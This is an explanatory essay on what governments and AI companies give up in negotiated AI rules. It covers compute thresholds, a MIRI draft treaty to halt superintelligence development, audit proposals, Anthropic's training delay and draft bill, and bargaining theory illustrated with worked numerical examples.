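# What is given up in compromises on international AI rules

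## What counts as a loss in a negotiated agreement

International AI rules are agreements among governments, often negotiated with companies, on how to develop and use artificial intelligence. The parties want different things, so each usually accepts a text that falls short of the one it would have written alone. A government that wanted binding limits may settle for a statement of principles. A company that wanted to test its own models in private may agree to let outsiders test them. Whether either has lost anything depends on what the deal is compared with, and people who disagree about whether a deal is a sell-out or a breakthrough are often comparing it with different things.

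### Who negotiates, and over what

Governments do most of the negotiating because only they can turn an international agreement into domestic law. The United States and China matter more than the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the strictest treaty drafts so far, would start with a governing council of just those two countries, on the grounds that their participation is key to any AI agreement. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to open a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

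Companies lobby over the rules, sign agreements, and must obey any national laws that follow, since they, rather than ministries, build most of the models. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published, alongside nine heads of state or government.

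Much of the argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which are expensive to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says large companies have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expected only a few companies to manage a frontier training run, once or twice a year.

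Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform while a model learns from its data. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The similar term FLOPS means operations per second and measures the speed of the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two because regulators have proposed limits on both. A chip cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOPS would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

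The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model falls under a rule. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. Other thresholds would go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes regulated thresholds, above which a developer needs a licence or accepts monitoring, from strict ones, above which the activity is illegal.

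Negotiators like compute because they can measure it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, that a developer can estimate it before building the model, and that whoever runs or monitors the data centre may be able to check it. But the report would use compute only as an easy first filter, since it predicts risk poorly. Two governments that agree on a compute threshold today also haven't settled which models it will cover in three years. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model may fall below it.

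Negotiators also bargain over the legal form of the text. The Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states, whatever its title. A declaration is generally not legally binding, though it may have political or moral force. The distinction can be unclear, and in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* the US State Department tells negotiators to confirm with one another that a non-binding text really is non-binding. Talmon (2021) observed in *Germany directs attention to questions surrounding non-legally binding international agreements* that governments now choose the weaker form in many fields where they would once have made a treaty. The deal to contain Iran's nuclear programme was one example. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected governments to do the same for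 AI, because negotiating and ratifying a treaty is slow and, on many AI questions, impossible for now.

The Paris text fits that forecast. It could not be a treaty in the Canadian sense because companies signed it, and the developers that signed it promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacks teeth. A government that wanted binding rules made a concession by signing it, but may still have been right to sign if the alternative was no text at all.

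### Three comparisons

A concession is a term that a party accepts although it would have preferred another. Measured against the party's ideal terms, every concession is a loss, so every party to a compromise has lost. Critics at home tend to make this comparison, which is the easiest to make because parties announce what they want. It is also the easiest to distort, because a government that asks for more will seem to have given up more under the same treaty.

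A harder test is whether the party got the deal it would have liked most among those the other parties would still have signed. If it did not, it may have bargained poorly, or the other side may have bargained well.

The remaining yardstick is the no-deal outcome, which is what a party can expect if the talks fail and so the least it will accept from a deal. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching sheet from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the point beyond which a party will not go its reservation point. The no-deal outcome is a forecast, and it can be much worse than the present because a party's rivals keep building AI if the talks collapse.

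A concession that is a heavy loss compared with a party's ideal outcome can still be a large gain compared with no deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical extreme case in which a US company builds a system able to do almost all remote work, and China threatens war because it fears the Americans will use the system to race on to superintelligence. The two governments then sign a mostly one-sided agreement under which China checks that US development is moving slowly. The United States gives up a lead it would much rather have kept, but avoids what might have been a nuclear war. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds the same logic in the nuclear treaties, where governments that considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk accepted international inspections they might otherwise have thought too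 expensive or intrusive.

All of this is hard to measure from outside, because knowing the best terms a party could have obtained requires knowing how far the others would have gone, and they have good reason to hide that. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats this uncertainty about the other side's "bottom line", and the bluffing it encourages, as a typical feature of international bargaining. The size of a loss also depends on whose loss is counted. A cap on training might force a developer to drop most of its plans for the year while its government gives up very little.

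### A cap and some inspections

Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating over a cap on training compute and over inspections of data centres. A wants a high cap and light inspections, while B wants a low cap and thorough inspections. The result on the cap, x₁, and the result on inspections, x₂, can each fall anywhere from 0, which is what A wants, to 1, which is what B wants. A values a deal at 8(1 − x₁) + 2(1 − x₂), and B values it at 3x₁ + 7x₂. Either state would score 10 if it got its way on both issues, but A cares mostly about the cap and B mostly about inspections. If the talks fail, each scores 4.

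| Outcome | Cap (x₁) | Inspections (x₂) | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's ideal terms | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B's ideal terms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Both issues halved | ½ | ½ | 5 | 5 |
| Issues traded | 0 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| No deal | – | – | 4 | 4 |

Halving both issues is a bad bargain, even though it looks fair and leaves each side a point better off than no deal. A gave up 4 points by moving halfway on the cap, and B gained only 1.5 from that. B gave up 3.5 points on inspections, and A gained only 1. If B yields fully on the cap and A accepts full inspections, A rises from 5 to 8 and B from 5 to 7. Negotiators call this kind of trade across issues logrolling. The survey *Negotiation Analysis* describes a tension between claiming value for oneself and creating it jointly, and the halved deal shows what can happen when both sides attend only to claiming.

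A's halfway move on the cap was a wasteful concession, because another deal would have left both states better off. A did have to concede something, since B will never sign A's ideal terms, which are worth nothing to B. A gives up the least in bringing B up to 4 if it leaves the cap alone and moves four-sevenths of the way on inspections. A then loses about 1.1 points and keeps roughly 8.9, the best it could have obtained. The halved deal therefore leaves A 5 points below its ideal, 3.9 below its best obtainable terms and 1 above no deal. The traded deal leaves A 2 points below its ideal, 0.9 below its best obtainable terms and 4 above no deal.

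B would have signed without the leftover 0.9, so A did not strictly need to concede it. But A could have kept it only by taking 3 points from B, so neither side wasted anything. B's best obtainable terms, with full inspections and the cap halfway, are worth 8.5. Any deal gives the two states at most 15 points between them, so A cannot get 8.9 while B gets 8.5. At least one negotiator must accept less than the best obtainable terms, however well both negotiate.

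The deals worth more than 4 to both states form the agreement zone, the set of deals that every party prefers to its no-deal outcome. The zone usually contains more than one deal. Fearon points out that there are almost always many ways to write an arms or environmental treaty, and that states still disagree about which version to adopt even when they would all gain from any of several.

The zone can also be empty. If inspections are off the agenda and stay as A wishes, even the lowest cap is worth only 3 to B, so B walks away. Narrowing the negotiation therefore prevents a deal in this example. Better prospects outside an agreement can also prevent one. If each state expected 8 without an agreement, no combination of cap and inspections would satisfy both. In Rowe's account, there is then no settlement unless one side's reservation point moves.

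Sometimes one side can save the talks with a side payment, which is money, access or a favour on another matter given in return for a concession. Suppose A expects 6 points without a deal and B expects 8. The trade would give A 8 and B 7, so B refuses. Moving the cap far enough to raise B to 8 would lower A to about 5.3, so A would refuse. If A instead pays B money that both value at 1.5 points, A ends with 6.5 and B with 8.5, and both do better than they would without a deal.

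Access to AI chips and models can also serve as such compensation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest AI chips, which are scarce, conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. In the war scenario above, China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Money is safer than chips or models, which increase the capability that the agreement is meant to limit. A state that provides them to secure a signature may undermine the treaty's purpose.

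The example may overstate the advantage of trading in real talks, because it assumes that values rise in a straight line, so half an inspection regime is worth exactly half of a full one. If a handful of inspections would catch most cheating, B loses little by accepting half, and splitting the difference looks much better. If half-measures catch nobody, splitting is even worse than in the table. *Negotiation Strategies under Sigmoid Preferences* examines how the choice between splitting and trading changes when values are S-shaped, meaning that the first steps add little value, the middle ones a lot and the last ones little again.

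### What AI negotiators have to trade

Real talks on AI involve more than two parties and more issues than a cap and inspections. Each additional member must prefer the agreement to no deal, so stricter terms tend to mean fewer members. Strict terms are also harder to enforce, because the more a party gives up under a rule, the more it gains by secretly breaking it. Detecting violations requires inspections, and inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may expose secrets that a rival can use. State A put only 2 points on inspections, but it would put far more on them if the inspectors could learn how its best models work.

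Scope raises a similar difficulty. The existing compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys all leave out inference, the computation a model uses after training, even though developers can make a model more capable by using more computation at that stage. A wider rule would close that gap, but inspectors would have more to monitor and governments would have more to object to. Duration also involves a trade-off. Finke expects governments to want a way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, but an easy exit makes the promise worth less to everyone who stays. A fixed end date leaves no room for dispute about when the agreement ends, but it may arrive before anyone knows how to build the next models safely.

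## What AI proposals ask states and companies to give up

Members of an AI agreement give up the most if it stops development, and less if it lets development continue under supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop development. MIRI is a US group whose researchers fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close a given model is to being able to do this, most of the articles restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence.

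### A halt

Under the MIRI draft, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to open its training code and data to the agreement's technical staff, use only approved methods, and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

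These limits are low. The MIRI draft bans training altogether above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's duties for the largest models begin. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about three times the MIRI limit. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach that limit in under three hours. The drafters set the ban below the frontier to leave a margin in case algorithms improve. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, so negotiators could change them and keep the rest of the design.

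Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into a declared facility. It would register the chips' location, type and quantity, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of a smaller, unregistered cluster couldn't quickly train anything that the draft bans. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

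The draft also restricts research, which it describes as unfortunate but necessary. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in two years a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The restrictions therefore cover research on better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish work in these areas. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

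Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project's computers, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, even if the project's country had not joined. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. A state that left would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and could still be attacked.

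### An audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which developers could keep building larger models as long as those models passed audits. It leaves the compute threshold to national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models for governments. The proposals it reviews put the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so a government that accepted this treaty in principle would still have most of the negotiating left to do.

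Public evaluators would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with some access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the member state would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

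How much milder this is than a halt depends on who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but evaluations cannot yet show that a model is safe, as the UK's institute has acknowledged. If the institutes demand strong evidence of safety, developers may be unable to supply it, and the audit becomes a halt. If the institutes are satisfied when tests find nothing alarming, a developer loses some time and privacy but can continue. Two governments could sign the same text while expecting different standards of evidence.

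### The leading state and the trailing state

The United States leads China in AI, but not by much. The MIRI drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, citing a comparison of countries' models by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the lead of US companies over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. That figure is his own judgement, and he has an interest in how governments see the race. Neither estimate is much of a guide to models that companies or governments have not released.

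A halt would leave the United States with the models it already has. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and their owners could keep using them. But the country would lose the benefit of its head start. A six-month lead might decide a race that ends soon, but it would matter little after the MIRI halt, which could last for decades. The audit treaty could shrink the lead itself. The most capable models would probably be the first to fail an audit, so American developers would have to pause while Chinese developers caught up.

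The leading state would also give up secrecy and some of its freedom to act. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for a medium-sized American training run, and American inspectors could refuse a Chinese one. The rules would also cover military and intelligence data centres. The draft allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive sites, but acknowledges that other members may find this unfair. A government that signed would also accept that the agreement allows others to bomb its data centres if it cheats.

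China would give up its chance to catch up with the United States. It could not train a model to match the best American ones, and the ban on chip research would stop it from closing the gap in hardware. It could not count on buying chip-making equipment either, because any sale to a member would need the agreement of the whole governing council, on which the United States would have a veto. The MIRI drafters think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Beijing would have to register any in large clusters, which would reveal how well it had evaded American export controls.

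In return, China would get an equal seat on the council and a veto of its own. The United States would accept a rival's veto over its most important industry. Whether either government would find the deal worthwhile depends on what it expects to happen without one.

### Smaller states

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a cap on training would take little from them directly, but they would lose influence and perhaps access. Under the MIRI draft, the two council members could amend the agreement by themselves. They could ignore changes recommended by other members, though those members would not have to pay for the regular budget. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its status is disputed, so the drafters hope it would declare itself bound and open its sites to inspectors without formally joining, as it does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

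Access to the technology would depend on membership. Regulators would normally approve sales of AI chips to members and refuse sales to everyone else. The drafters suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using models remotely. A small state that joins would therefore avoid a loss that the agreement itself imposes, but it may still be worse off than if the agreement did not exist.

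Benefit-sharing proposals would give smaller states a more positive reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues review joint research, a share of AI resources and technology, and trade rules that favour members as incentives, and consider the last two the most promising. Under a trade proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A leading state may also benefit from sharing by gaining customers abroad. The MIRI draft would reduce the danger of using chips as a side payment by keeping large clusters under inspection after the sale.

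Joint research is more contentious. Several proposals would ban private companies from training the largest models but let an international laboratory do so. A small state could then have a stake in the most advanced AI without building any. But the laboratory would be building the models that the agreement is meant to prevent or delay, and everyone would have to trust it. The MIRI drafters accept a jointly monitored project only after researchers have a long record of solving safety problems.

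### Companies

Under a halt, a company could keep selling access to its existing models. Its rivals would face the same freeze, so the company might keep its place in the market, but it would lose the sales that a better model would have brought. It could not make up those sales by heavily retraining an old model. Under the audit treaty, it could still release new models, but the release dates would depend partly on the evaluators. A pause late in development would be especially expensive, because the company would already have paid for most of the training.

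Both proposals would expose trade secrets. Under the MIRI draft, a company that wanted to train even a medium-sized model would have to let inspectors see all of its code and data. The audit treaty would let public evaluators look inside the model and require cloud companies to report how much computing their customers use. If those usage figures leaked, a competitor could learn a good deal from them alone.

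Researchers might lose more under a halt than their employers. The MIRI draft would allow American and Chinese officials to interview people who had worked on restricted topics and to track their jobs and whereabouts. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. It counts 2,708 contributors named in papers and announcements for six leading models, then raises the figure to allow for companies that publish no such lists. The number of people affected could be far larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million, though only a small share of those employees do research.

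### Anthropic's six-week delay

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave up some time without any agreement. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). The delay moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

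Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, Anthropic gave up nearly half of such a lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. A single day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that any delay must hurt a company financially. Rivals could still take advantage of the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) noted that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but a company can support future rules while it keeps training.

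The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The nonprofit research group wants to postpone superintelligence to 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research.

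The same model gives better results for a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new AI model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait as an experiment. If that rule applied throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All of these estimated delays are midpoints of very wide ranges, and they depend on how the group thinks AI will speed up its own development.

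Even so, the comparison is useful for negotiators. A 14-day wait would slow progress several times as much as the six-week one if a company applied it to each new model, though a company could present the six weeks as the bigger sacrifice. A government that bargains over the length of a delay may win a long pause in an activity that matters little. The main purpose of Anthropic's decision, however, was to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour. A forecast of when capabilities arrive measures neither, so the two or three days are not the decision's whole benefit.

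Lifland objects that Amodei relies too heavily on slowing down within the United States. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It should resume only if those talks fail, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The disagreement depends largely on how long the safety work will take. The United States can fit a few months of work within its lead and concede nothing to China, but no American lead is long enough for ten years of work, which would require the country to bargain.

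### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can also offer concessions in exchange for something they want. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft US law that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

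The bill would also let the government use such a report to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge would decide whether to halt the model, and the law would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

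Anthropic gave up fairly little by offering outside evaluation. The US and UK safety institutes had already tested one of its models in 2024, with the company's cooperation. A law would make such testing compulsory for Anthropic, but also for its competitors. The override of state rules would have given the company fewer sets of rules to follow, while states that had written stricter ones would have lost them.

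Safety advocates attacked Anthropic’s draft AI bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Hashim also feared that passing a weak law would delay a stronger one. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the criticism left Anthropic on the defensive.

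Anthropic replied that the draft contained sensible policies that it had promoted openly since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, added that lawmakers had wanted to see those ideas in legal language. He said the text left out some measures the company would eventually like, including some proposals for slowing development that were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) counters in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that although everyone understands a circulated bill falls short of its sponsor's ideal, it still shows what the sponsor is asking for, and lawmakers may treat it as the starting point. On this view, Anthropic had signalled that it would accept a weak compromise before anyone had pressed it to.

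Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei went further than the draft in his November essay. He wanted evaluators inside the companies to have roughly the same access as employees, and the government to be able to block internal training as well as public releases when the risk to the public is unacceptable. That supports Cimino's claim that Anthropic would accept more than the October text required. However, an essay commits the company to much less than a bill would, and Congress had the weaker version first.

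## How bargaining decides who concedes

An early offer like Anthropic's draft bill may influence a negotiation, but bargaining theorists put more weight on the parties' no-deal outcomes. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash turned this idea into a formula. It multiplies the parties' gains over their no-deal outcomes and picks the deal with the largest product.

### The split depends on the no-deal outcomes

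Suppose a state that leads in AI and a state that follows can divide a deal worth 100 however they like. If the talks fail, the leader expects 50 and the follower 20, so the deal creates 30 more than the 70 they would have without it. The product of their gains is largest when each gains 15, which gives the leader 65 and the follower 35. An equal split would give the leader 50, no more than it expects without a deal.

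If the follower's no-deal outcome falls to 10, the deal creates a joint gain of 40. Each state gains 20, so the split becomes 70 and 30. The follower concedes 5 points more than before, although the issues under negotiation are the same.

Export controls on AI chips can have this effect. If the leader stops selling chips, the follower slows down and can expect a worse outcome if the talks fail. In the example, the leader gains half a point of the deal for every point the follower's no-deal outcome drops. But export controls also reduce sales for the leader's chip companies. If the leader's no-deal outcome dropped by 10 as well, the split would return to 65 and 35. The follower can also recover some of its bargaining position by smuggling chips or making its own.

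The leader could also reach 70 by raising its own no-deal outcome from 50 to 60, perhaps by training a better model before the talks start. Both states therefore have a reason to speed up AI development in the months before they negotiate a limit.

Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The parties leave no gains unclaimed, and parties in identical positions get identical shares. The deal does not change if a party measures value in different units, or if deals the parties would not have chosen are removed. Under the formula, the parties in the earlier example of a cap and inspections trade one issue for the other.

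Applying the formula to two governments requires further assumptions. Each must know how much the other values every possible deal, as well as having no deal. They must be equally patient and skilled, keep to any deal they sign, and each act as a single person would. Under the formula, they also settle immediately, so it cannot explain why talks drag on.

### Holding out for better terms

Fearon built a model in which two states bargain over two possible deals. Both would prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. They first have to agree on which deal to adopt, which can take a long time, and then have to enforce it.

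In the bargaining stage, each state decides how long to hold out. Both suffer from the lack of an agreement, for example through an arms race, until one gives in and accepts the deal the other prefers. Fearon treats the state with less to lose by waiting as the more powerful one.

The enforcement stage is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Repetition can give them a reason to keep the deal. In Fearon's model, a state that cheats gains until the other notices, and then cooperation ends for good. States are more likely to keep a deal if they can detect cheating quickly, if they gain little by cheating, and if they care a lot about the future. Between equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to keep because the state with the worse terms is more tempted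 to break it.

A long future makes a deal easier to keep, but it also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms. If a treaty will last for decades, so will the benefit of better terms. An extra benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 10 today to a state that discounts the future by 10% a year, and 20 to a state that discounts it by 5%. A patient state also loses less by waiting, because a deal signed next year is worth almost as much to it as one signed now.

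In one of Fearon's numerical examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and both states discount future benefits by 10% a year. They settle within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest pattern of behaviour the model allows. With a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives a 39% chance of settling within a year, and the average wait doubles from one year to two.

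These numbers hold only if there are just two possible deals. If states can split the difference however they like and know how much delay hurts each other, standard bargaining models predict that they will agree immediately. If they are unsure how much delay hurts each other, the theory has no single prediction, but long standoffs are still possible because a state can hold out to show that it can withstand delay. Fearon expects a long future to cause a standoff in some negotiations but not all.

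Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote in a memo that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output forever, and that the United States' greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials of the time preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement the Soviet Union might accept, which would mean that no agreement was acceptable to both sides. Fearon thinks that Dulles and President Eisenhower saw the race as costly but expected the Soviets to give in first.

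Another explanation for the delay is that neither side could check on the other. The Soviets refused inspections on their territory, and the two governments bargained seriously over missiles only after satellites let them count launchers. Fearon accepts that this mattered. But the governments kept haggling once they had satellites, and the main obstacles to the 1972 arms agreements were which missiles to count and how many each side could have. The case is consistent with the model but does not prove it, because one official's memo cannot show why two governments failed to agree for years.

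The model also implies that governments won't bargain hard over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. They may sign something vague instead, or not negotiate at all. Governments may therefore settle for a weak AI declaration because they doubt they could enforce a stronger one, rather than because they see no use for it.

Bargaining over AI differs from Fearon's model in at least two ways. First, governments that expect superintelligence within a few years have less reason to hold out, but also less reason to keep their promises. Second, a state in the model can always retaliate when it discovers cheating, but a state that cheated its way to far better AI might be too strong to punish. Fearon treats worry about relative gains (gains compared with a rival's) as a commitment problem of this kind. A state turns down a beneficial deal because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit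 the strength it would gain from the deal. Such fears block a deal only if the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of power between them. The 65–35 split preserves it in a simple sense, because the leader is 30 points ahead with or without the deal.

### One common commitment or several separate ones

Negotiators may be able to reduce haggling by changing what they negotiate over. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested this in a laboratory. Groups of four negotiated over how much each person would pay into a common pot that benefited all of them, though not equally. They negotiated by computer without meeting, nobody mentioned climate change, and their earnings depended on their decisions.

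*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* compared three ways of negotiating. In the first, each person made an individual commitment, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. In the second, the group negotiated a package of different contributions for different members, as governments did for the Kyoto Protocol. In the third, the group negotiated one minimum contribution that applied to everyone, much like a minimum carbon price. According to the paper's summary, the single minimum produced substantially more cooperation than either alternative.

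A common minimum contribution can help. Suppose four people can contribute, and each unit contributed gives every one of them 0.4. Someone who contributes one more unit alone gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. If a common minimum rises by one unit, everybody contributes one more and gets back 1.6. A selfish person would therefore vote for a higher minimum but would not contribute more voluntarily.

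The result weakens the case for trading across issues. A tailored package can in principle suit everybody better than a single number, but it gives negotiators more to argue about. In talks on AI rules, a common compute threshold would leave one number to settle, whereas under separate national pledges each government could promise little and hope that others promise more.

An experiment in which four people share a pot is very different from a negotiation between the United States and China. Everyone in the experiment gained when others contributed, but in an AI race, a government may want its rival to hold back mainly so that it can get ahead. It would then not want to be bound by the same limit. Governments with leading developers would also have a reason to demand exceptions from a single cap.

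### The price at home

Governments also have to negotiate with their own citizens, legislators and officials. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game. Negotiators look for terms that the other side will accept, while people at home decide, formally or informally, whether to approve them. Putnam calls the deals that would win approval in a country its win-set. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

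A small win-set can be an advantage. Suppose the follower's parliament will reject any deal that gives it less than 40. The leader then does better to accept 60 than to insist on 65 and end up with its no-deal outcome of 50. American negotiators used their legislature's limits this way in the Panama Canal talks, when the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the leader's own legislature insists on at least 70, no division of 100 will satisfy both countries.

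The need for approval at home also makes promises less reliable. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused to do so. Putnam calls this involuntary defection because the negotiators meant to keep their word but could not. Other governments may hesitate to make concessions to a country whose legislature often rejects what its negotiators have agreed to.

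Divisions at home can also make agreement easier. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to spend more to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Officials in both governments already wanted those policies but had been losing the argument at home, so their country's apparent concession gave them what they wanted.

When the win-set is too small, a leader can try to enlarge it by offering something to opponents at home. The Obama administration did so for New START, a treaty with Russia signed in April 2010 to limit long-range nuclear weapons. A Senate committee approved it in September by 14 votes to 4 (Woolf 2011, *The New START Treaty*), but ratification needed two-thirds of the senators voting. Two Republican senators, Jon Kyl and Bob Corker, said they could not support cuts in nuclear forces without adequate attention to modernising the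 forces that remained.

The administration promised to seek more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The yearly figures for 2011 to 2020 in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2010) total between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion. The plan included another $100 billion for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads, according to Reif (2013), in *Fact Sheet*.

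Of the $85 billion planned for warheads over ten years, probably between $5 billion and $22 billion was the price of the treaty, depending on how much the administration would have asked for anyway. Warheads need maintenance with or without a treaty, and ten years at the 2010 level would have cost $64 billion. The increase was therefore about $21–22 billion, some of which only covered inflation. The administration's first ten-year plan, sent to Congress in May, already included $80 billion. The updated plan in November, as the Senate vote approached, added about $5 billion.

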